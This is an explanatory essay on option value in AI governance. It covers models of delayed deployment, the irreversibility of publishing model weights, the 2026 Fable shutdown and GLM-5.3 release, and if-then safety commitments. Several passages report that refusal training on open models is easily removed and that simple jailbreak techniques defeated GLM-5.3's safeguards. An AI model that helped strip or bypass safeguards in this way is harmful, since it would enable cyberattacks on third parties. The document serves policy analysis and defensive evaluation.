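# Keeping options open in AI governance: irreversible releases, conditional rules and the choice to wait

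## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible decision?

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Economists developed the idea to study decisions about preserving wilderness and building factories. In the past few years, several have applied it to artificial intelligence, where governments and companies must decide how quickly to release systems whose harms nobody can yet measure well. Some of these decisions are easy to reverse and others are not, and the question is how much weight to give that difference.

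Whether a release can be undone depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access as a service, which it can switch off. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time.

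Suppose a couple own a house and are thinking of moving to another city. They can sell now, or they can rent out the house and rent a home in the new city for a year. Keeping the house gives them a real option, which is the ability, but not the obligation, to take a step later, in this case to sell. Renting costs them money, but it lets them find out whether they like the city before they sell a house they could get back only by buying it again, probably at a loss. A decision is irreversible in this sense if nobody can undo it once it proves mistaken, or can do so only with great difficulty or expense. The option is worth nothing if they learn nothing during the year, or if they would sell regardless of what they learned. Staying put can also be hard to reverse, for example if the job that prompted the move will be gone in twelve months.

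The idea entered economics through conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered natural land that a developer could build on now or later. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting keeps both choices open. They showed that if the planner may learn more about what the wild land is worth, preservation deserves a bonus on top of its expected benefits, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the reasoning to business investment, treating the chance to build a factory as something like a financial option. Building uses up the option, so the factory has to earn back both its cost and the value of the lost chance to wait.

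Later work on pollution found that both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Emissions pile up and stay, which is a reason to cut them early. But if a power station installs expensive equipment to cut them and the pollutant turns out to be harmless, it cannot get its money back, so there is also a reason to wait.

### A bad deployment and a bad law

In AI policy, too, both a harmful deployment and a bad law may be hard to undo. People may have come to rely on the deployed system, or copies of it may have spread. A law can be hard to reverse because legislatures are slow to revisit statutes, firms have already paid to comply, and a company that the law kept out of a market may never come back.

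*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues against passing AI bills yet. Rinehart says regulators hold a "regulatory real option": they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they have better information. A new rule therefore has to justify both its direct costs and the flexibility it uses up. In his view, AI would still be subject to law in the meantime. By his count, federal bodies have already issued over 500 rules, standards and similar documents that bear on AI, and he also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He concedes that keeping the option open creates uncertainty for companies, which is why some of them lobby for federal rules.

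Gibson and Tang (2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same theory but tend toward the opposite conclusion. They treat AI regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Because the harm from AI could be "near-existential", they think policymakers should err on the side of caution, then monitor the results and be willing to revise the rules.

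Rinehart agrees with Gibson and Tang about option value but disagrees with them about facts that the theory takes as given. His argument works where a later law could still stop the harm, which is plausible for biased hiring software because a court can order it out of use. The argument is much weaker for anything that spreads beyond recall while legislators wait. His remark that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks also assumes that something useful can still be done after detection. Gibson and Tang's precautionary statute keeps options open only if somebody later reopens it. Otherwise, it is another decision that is hard to undo. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* tries to avoid both problems by combining few new restrictions now with a large build-up of the government's capacity to regulate later.

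### Five plans for the same technology

The value of waiting can be worked out by hand in a simple model from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). In each of two periods, a single planner chooses how widely to deploy a technology that may be harmful. Suppose full deployment brings a benefit of 1 per period, and there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case full deployment also does harm of 4 per period. The planner values a benefit in the second period at 0.9 times the same benefit in the first.

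A period of full deployment is therefore worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 on average. A planner who deploys fully and can never withdraw gets 0.2 in the first period and a discounted 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 in the second, for a total of 0.38. A planner who waits a period and learns nothing gets only the second period's 0.18.

Suppose instead that the planner waits for a test that settles the question. There is an 80% chance that the test clears the technology, which then yields its full benefit of 1 in the second period. Otherwise the planner never deploys it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Deploying immediately is better still if any harm shows up by the end of the first period and the planner can then withdraw the technology, because this also yields the 0.2 from the first period, for a total of 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.92.

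Deployment may also be partial but irreversible. Gans assumes that use exposes a harmful technology with a probability equal to x, the share deployed. The first period is worth 0.2x. In the second, a harmless technology is fully deployed and yields 1. A harmful technology that use has exposed stays at x and loses 3x (the harm of 4 less the benefit of 1, times the share). A harmful one that use has not exposed is fully deployed and loses 3. The second period is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.2 × [3x² + 3(1 − x)] before discounting, and the total value after discounting is 0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x². This peaks at 0.43 when x = 0.74/1.08, or about 69% deployment.

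| Plan | First period | Second period, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Deploy fully, no way back | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Deploy to 69%, no way back | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Wait for a conclusive test | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Deploy fully, reveal any harm, withdraw if harmful | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Knowing the truth in time to act on it is worth 0.54 (a 20% chance of avoiding a net loss of 3, discounted by 0.9), and this accounts for most of the differences in the table. It is the difference in value between the conclusive test and the empty wait (0.72 against 0.18), and between deployment with an exit and deployment without one (0.92 against 0.38). Waiting lowers the value by 0.2. So if a test catches only a share s of harmful technologies, waiting for it is worth 0.18 + 0.54s. That is better than full irreversible deployment when s is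 above about 37%, and better than the best partial deployment when s is above about 47%. A proposal to delay AI in order to study it therefore needs an estimate of s, which calls for delay rarely include.

The last plan's top score of 0.92 also rests on the generous assumptions that deployment always reveals harm and that withdrawing the technology ends it. If deployment reveals harm only some of the time, the plan beats a conclusive test only if it does so in at least 63% of harmful cases. If a year of use does damage that continues after the product is withdrawn, the plan does not earn 0.92, even though the product can be switched off.

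### If time alone brings harms to light

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known model in which society learns about harms by waiting, through time, research or testing rather than wider use. The economy in the model has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely to happen.

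A sector should switch, they find, once this inequality holds:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ]

The left side is the immediate gain. Qₙ and Qₒ measure the quality of the new and old technologies, and α adjusts for how well the new one suits the sector, so αQₙ − Qₒ is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the expected loss. Its first three factors are μ, the probability currently assigned to the technology being the disastrous kind; λ, the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is; and η, the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds up what a sector that cannot switch back loses permanently. The first term is the output of the old technology, growing at rate gₒ and discounted at rate ρ. The second is the damage δ in excess of what the new technology produces, growing at the new technology's rate gₙ. Irreversibility is the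 only reason for caution in the model, because if every sector could switch back, η would be zero, the right side would vanish, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produced more.

Adoption should therefore be gradual, with the least dangerous sectors going first. In one illustration, the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous, the expected time until any disaster is 20 years, and half of the sectors are unable to stop using the technology when the disaster comes. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster, partly because the damage grows with it and partly because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

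The extra two decades come from the denominator ρ − gₙ. Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, so each unit of yearly excess damage is multiplied by 1/0.014, or about 71, in the planner's calculation when growth is 2.6%, and by 1/0.002, or 500, when growth is 3.8%. Because the result depends so heavily on the gap between two uncertain percentages, it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its length in years. The model also can't handle growth above the discount rate, the case of most interest to people who expect AI to transform the economy.

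Faster growth calls for less adoption only under some conditions. This may not hold in the early years, when faster growth mainly widens the new technology's lead. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth calls for more adoption. But any chance that the damage is large makes it best to wait longer, even if the expected damage is small.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so a sector that society would want to adopt last may adopt first. A uniform tax slows adoption without changing the order, while barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a fixed date does change it. Acemoglu and Lensman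 show that some version of that rule always improves on leaving firms unregulated.

### If harms come to light only in use

In that model, society learns at the same pace however many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes when society learns by use, meaning it can discover harms only by deploying the technology.

If the planner can withdraw a technology, the chance to learn from using it favours deploying faster. In the worked example, deployment breaks even at a 25% chance of harm if the planner learns nothing from it, but is worth trying at any chance of harm up to 1.9/4.9, or about 39%, if the planner can learn from it and withdraw. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would make the limit 61%, but the payoff in its proof gives a plus sign.) A planner who puts the chance of harm between 25% and 39% should therefore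 try the technology despite expecting it to do more harm than good.

When deployment can't be reversed, the result depends on how optimistic the planner is. In the example, an optimistic planner who would have deployed fully deploys only to 69%, to avoid being wholly committed if bad news comes. For a mildly pessimistic planner who sees a 26% chance of harm, deployment that teaches nothing loses on average. Yet the same payoffs favour deploying to about 47%, because the information is worth more than the small expected loss. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head". That description fits the reversible case but overstates the result in the irreversible one, where the optimistic planner still holds back.

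Gans argues that testing before release works for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs and building materials, but works badly when the effects depend on how people respond. Generative AI in schools may demotivate students by making assessment harder, or it may give them a personal tutor, and no trial before release can show how a whole school system will adjust. Acemoglu and Lensman use nearly the same example to illustrate irreversibility: once language models are in secondary schools, it may be impossible to roll them back even if they turn out to harm learning. Neither waiting nor a full launch works well for a harm that only wide use reveals and that wide use also makes permanent.

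In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small trials as an alternative to a pause in AI development. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this idea in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited experiment, then uses the experiment's results to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. Taxing the harm is not enough in their model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes. How much a regulator can learn from a small trial depends on the harm. A trial in one school district can show whether pupils stop writing their own essays, but not what would happen to a labour market in which every graduate had stopped.

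### A ceiling that moves with the evidence

With most technologies, people learn both from wider use and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that raises the level of a technology in steps, can never lower it, and learns from each step and each period that passes. The two kinds of learning can interact, since a side effect may appear only after years of wide use. A regulator observes the firm and knows at most as much as it does. The regulator worries that the firm bears less of the harm than society does or keeps more of the gain.

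The rule they derive is an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on the technology's level at each date that the regulator adjusts as its own evidence comes in. The firm can choose any level up to the ceiling without paying anything, but it can't go higher. To set the ceiling, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has.

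The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so a "robust" rule is the one whose worst outcome for society, across all the possibilities, is better than that of any other rule. The speed limit is robust because it lets a firm stay below the limit. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so if its private information makes it hold back, society would want it to hold back too. A tax that pushed firms up to the limit, or punished them for approaching it, would undermine this.

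A rule is "time-consistent" if the regulator never has reason to drop it, meaning that whatever has happened so far, no other rule would leave society at least as well off in every case the regulator still thinks possible and better off in some. If a rule fails this test, the regulator may later repeal it, and a firm that expects the repeal can speed up or stall to influence what replaces it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit is the only robust rule that is time-consistent, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. A government could therefore adopt it without having to bind its successors. However, the proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, and elections can change them.

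Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that the practical questions remain open, namely where the ceiling should be, who decides, and how anyone would monitor and enforce it. The model also assumes that technology has a single measurable "level". For AI, that might be computing power, scores on tests of dangerous abilities or the number of users, and a ceiling on one of these would not limit the others.

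### What a rival does to the sums

All three models leave out things that matter for AI. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is indifferent to risk, which is a strange assumption when the possible harms include extinction. Gans sets aside the worry that AI will concentrate economic and political power, doubting that learning about the technology would help much with that. The largest omission is rivalry, since in none of the models can a rival go ahead with the technology while the authority waits. Gans has one planner, Koh and Sanguanmoo have one regulator and one firm, and the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman are in separate sectors and do not race each other.

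Splitting the worked example between two countries shows how much depends on this. Each country keeps the whole benefit of its own deployment, while the harm of 4 falls half at home and half abroad. If both wait for a conclusive test, each gets 0.72, as before. If one deploys at once while the other waits, the first gets 1.14, or (1 − 0.2 × 2) × 1.9, because it bears only half of the harm it causes, and the second gets −0.04. If both deploy, each gets 0.38. Deploying is therefore better for each country whatever the other does, but when both deploy they get roughly half of what they would have got if both had waited. The test is as good as before, but neither country can make the technology wait on its own.

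Policymakers act country by country, as Gans points out, so a country that waits may also learn from what happens when rivals deploy AI, without running the trial at home. If enough countries rely on this, too few trials will take place.

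## Can a release of model weights be undone?

Publishing a model's weights is the standard example of an irreversible decision about AI. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made this case in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), three years before the events that tested it. They count any open-weight model as open-source, whatever its licence, because licence terms are hard to enforce and won't deter someone planning serious harm.

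### What a developer gives up by publishing

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can screen requests, monitor for misuse, ban users and fix a flaw for everyone at once. If customers want to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), the developer can inspect their training data first. If these measures aren't enough, the developer can withdraw the model.

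None of these controls apply once a model's weights are published. Anyone with a copy can run it without the filters, fine-tune away its refusals or train it to be more dangerous. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used open models to develop an attack that then worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. If the developer issues a corrected version, nobody has to adopt it. Ordinary software updates protect the people who install them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes something it could do, and the users who most want that ability will keep the old version.

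Openness also helps people find and fix flaws, and for ordinary software this usually outweighs the help it gives attackers. Attackers would probably find the bugs anyway, and a patch is usually easy to make, complete and quick to distribute. Seger and colleagues doubt that the same holds for AI. Developers often cannot find the source of a model's bad behaviour, their fixes tend to be partial, and some misuse calls for changes in society rather than in the model. They call this conclusion tentative because the balance varies from model to model.

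They advise developers not to openly release some highly capable models, "at least not initially". They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme harms, but that the next generation might. "Initially" matters because a developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, once defences have improved, but cannot take back weights it has already published. Withholding therefore has some option value.

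The value of waiting to release model weights depends on whether people could still discover new risks after the release, and on whether someone else would publish an equivalent model anyway. If a rival has already published an equivalent model online, withholding the weights protects nobody.

A model's risks can come to light long after its release. Seger and colleagues point out that users sometimes discover new abilities many months later, and that fine-tuning a model or linking it to other tools can produce abilities that no test of the original would have shown. Late discoveries are much less likely with a small model well behind the frontier, because people have long experience with similar models.

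### Eighteen days without Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company limited access to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar tool. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws. Anthropic later released Fable, a public version with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards.

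On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, because it feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards. The ban covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States and would have included some of Anthropic's own employees, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted and Fable was available again.

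The June order worked because one company held the weights and could comply. No order could have done the same to published weights, because it would not have reached the copies already downloaded. Export controls cannot reach those copies either. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

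Switching a model off does not undo everything, because users keep whatever it has already produced, including any flaws it found in other people's software and any text that could help train a rival model.

A model that nobody can withdraw is attractive to users. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says one benefit of open weights is that providers cannot change or discontinue them. A company that had built its product on Fable had no such assurance in June. A week after the order, Lambert and Xu (2026) wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that they feared the government would restrict or even ban open models next.

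### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Being unable to withdraw a model matters more because most of its safeguards are lost when its weights are released. AISI explains that monitoring, banning users and running classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) all depend on control over access. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers met little resistance from recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals without difficulty.

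Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that simple techniques defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but AISI's experience with other open models supports the same conclusion.

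Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of their models' training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the request.

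Filtering suits specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. It is harder to see what a developer could leave out to prevent hacking, because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position on open weights, chief executive Dario Amodei also mentioned promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in a modular way. According to AISI, no current approach guarantees safety, but combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

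### How much time withholding buys

Even a developer that never publishes its weights cannot keep an ability to itself for long, because others catch up. In July 2026 AISI estimated how long this takes for cyberattack skills. It gave open and closed models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. It then paired each open model with the closed models that did about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched the best closed models of February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

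In a longer test, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a real one. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

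The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a compatible conclusion: GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released, but it was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI and estimates that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's broader index and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) both show shorter gaps in general ability.

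| Estimate | Ability | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

AISI's figure and Barry's come from different tests, so the difference between them does not show that the gap has widened again. The gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so defenders who get access before the public could have more time to prepare.

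On 28 August, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3 online. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports 50 working attacks in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures, reproduced in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), put the model slightly ahead of Fable 5 at finding flaws but behind it by a wider margin at exploiting them, so how soon an "equivalent" arrived depends on the task.

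Whether five months is enough depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find. Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw to attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn a web browser's security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The 10,000 flaws from Project Glasswing therefore measure what defenders learned from the head start, but only the repairs that reached users made anyone safer.

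The length of the head start also depends on what other developers decide. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, the head start would have lasted until someone else published a model as good. When several developers are about to publish, each may be right that holding back alone would gain the world only a few weeks, even though they could gain much more time if they all held back. The two countries in the worked example were in the same position, since each did better by deploying, regardless of what the other did.

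### Running costs and alarms that passed

The cost of running a large model might deter a casual attacker, but not a criminal gang that expects a large ransom. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, has argued that this cost limits misuse, and the hardware requirements partly support him. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary home computer. But people can rent the hardware, and using a model costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Training the largest version of Llama 2 cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, but Seger and colleagues estimated that the model could be run for about $4 an hour. At advertised prices, AISI's long network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. The attacks in Lee's study cost roughly $1,000 each.

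Lambert has also pointed out that the predicted disasters have been slow to arrive. By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for a ban. The lack of attributions is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts. However, a developer can't monitor attackers who run its model on their own machines, so this lack is less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one.

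Later that month there was a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though he also saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures alone cannot settle the argument about open weights, because they do not show which models people used to find the flaws, and defenders may have found some of them first.

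### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter defending open weights. Its 235 corporate signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent American restrictions, and he thought it reasonable to worry about these after what had happened to Fable. The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders may be unable to detect their failures, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They also argue that open weights let a wide community examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

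Keeping a model closed can leave people dependent on a few suppliers, and that dependence can be hard to reverse. Publishing the weights is only a partial remedy. Seger and colleagues accept that it spreads influence over how people adapt and use AI, but doubt that it does much to spread control over the training of new frontier models, which only a few organisations can afford. They also note that outside researchers can often test a model's behaviour through an interface, but need full or nearly full access to study its inner workings. Even with the weights, academics may lack the computers to run the largest models.

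It is harder to tell whether wide access favours defenders. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that it does, because defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. He also expects serious attackers to avoid closed models, where the developer would be watching them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Saxe also favours releasing more model weights, but much of his argument supports giving defenders wide, monitored access to closed models, which does not require publishing the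 weights.

Amodei replied to the letter three days after it appeared. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop the people likely to misuse them, who are not legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main example of why defenders may not keep up was biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

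Testing before release fits the GovAI argument well because it can reveal problems while the developer can still act on them. It will miss problems that people discover only later, and Amodei concedes that it would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. American practice has so far run counter to the GovAI argument. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, leaves out open ones, which companies cannot withdraw after release.

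### Leaks and copies

The letter's signatories also note that attackers can breach closed models. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone leaked them. Weights fit in files small enough to share easily, and Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent. A leaked model is as hard to recall as a published one, and its developer does not choose when it is released.

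A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training a weaker model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. If he is right, the lag that AISI measured depends partly on how well companies police the use of their closed models.

Leaks and distillation make withholding weights less effective, but it still limits access more than publishing does. Publishing is certain to make the full weights available to everyone, whereas theft may never happen, and a thief may prefer to keep the weights private. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons but guards it badly denies other people the model's benefits and gains little safety in return.

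### Between closed and open

Tiered release gives different people different levels of access. Auditors may only need to send requests to a model, while trusted researchers may also need to fine-tune it through an interface. A few may need the weights themselves. A developer can offer these through a gated download, checking each recipient's identity and marking each copy with a unique fingerprint, but the weights can still leak, as LLaMA's did. Seger and colleagues worry that developers will favour friendly researchers, and suggest that an independent body decide who gets access. A company can also pay members of the public to report safety failures, though an early trial by OpenAI drew over 1,500 submissions and yielded few discoveries that its own testers had not already made.

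Staged release widens access to a model over time. In the form that Seger and colleagues describe, the developer offers increasingly powerful versions through an interface, and at each stage watches how people use the model and adds protections before moving to the next. Because the weights stay private until the end, the developer can learn from this use and still withdraw access. However, the developer loses market share if competitors do not wait too, and the benefits reach everyone else later.

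Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent the time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who said this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

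A delay like this keeps a choice open only if some finding would lead the developer not to publish. Seger and colleagues argue that if a developer has to add many protections between stages to prevent harm, this is a strong sign that it should not release the weights, because users could then remove the protections. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring protect only the service Z.ai runs itself, and by that standard the need for them was a reason not to release the weights.

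## Can rules be written now that bind only when a danger appears?

A delay before release does more good if the developer has decided beforehand what would make it stop. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a model has a given capability, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic.

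Conditional rules are appealing because people can agree on them without agreeing on how near the danger is. Someone who expects the danger soon also expects the protections soon, while someone who doubts it will ever come expects the rule to require little more than some testing.

### Advice on building a weapon

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious user with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The commitment takes effect once a model can advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.

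Ideally, testers would give the model to a group of novices and see whether they built such a weapon more often than a group without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that use harmless substitutes, or have a human expert play the model's part over a chat service to learn where advice helps most. Usually they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is much easier than guiding a novice through the work, so a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with protections starting when the capability seems near.

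In the example, the developer needs two protections. Its safeguards must reliably stop even a determined user from getting the advice, and a "red team" tests this by trying to break them. The developer must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Publishing the weights would defeat both protections, though Karnofsky leaves open whether the benefits of openness could sometimes justify the risk.

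A developer that cannot provide the protections should not deploy such a model or even store it. In practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. Karnofsky allows voluntary commitments to include an escape clause for when a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. He thinks the method suits catastrophes that can be prevented in advance, but not harms that build up through many small incidents.

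### From Seoul to Claude Opus 4

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. If no protections could keep the risk below those thresholds, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise was voluntary. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) count twelve companies that have published such frameworks.

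Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first use of that level. Classifiers screened requests and answers for help with weapons. New security measures, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, made the model's weights harder to steal.

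Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution and never concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 did so much better than the previous model on the relevant tests that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

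Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He helped to run the policy, so he is not a neutral judge, but the protections are real and some other companies have since added similar classifiers. The commitment worked because Anthropic treated an unclear result as a trigger, which it could do because it found the burden of ASL-3 reasonable. This is much harder to do when the trigger requires a company to stop training new models.

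### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop

Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It now presents stricter measures, such as protecting model weights from theft by states, as recommendations for the whole industry.

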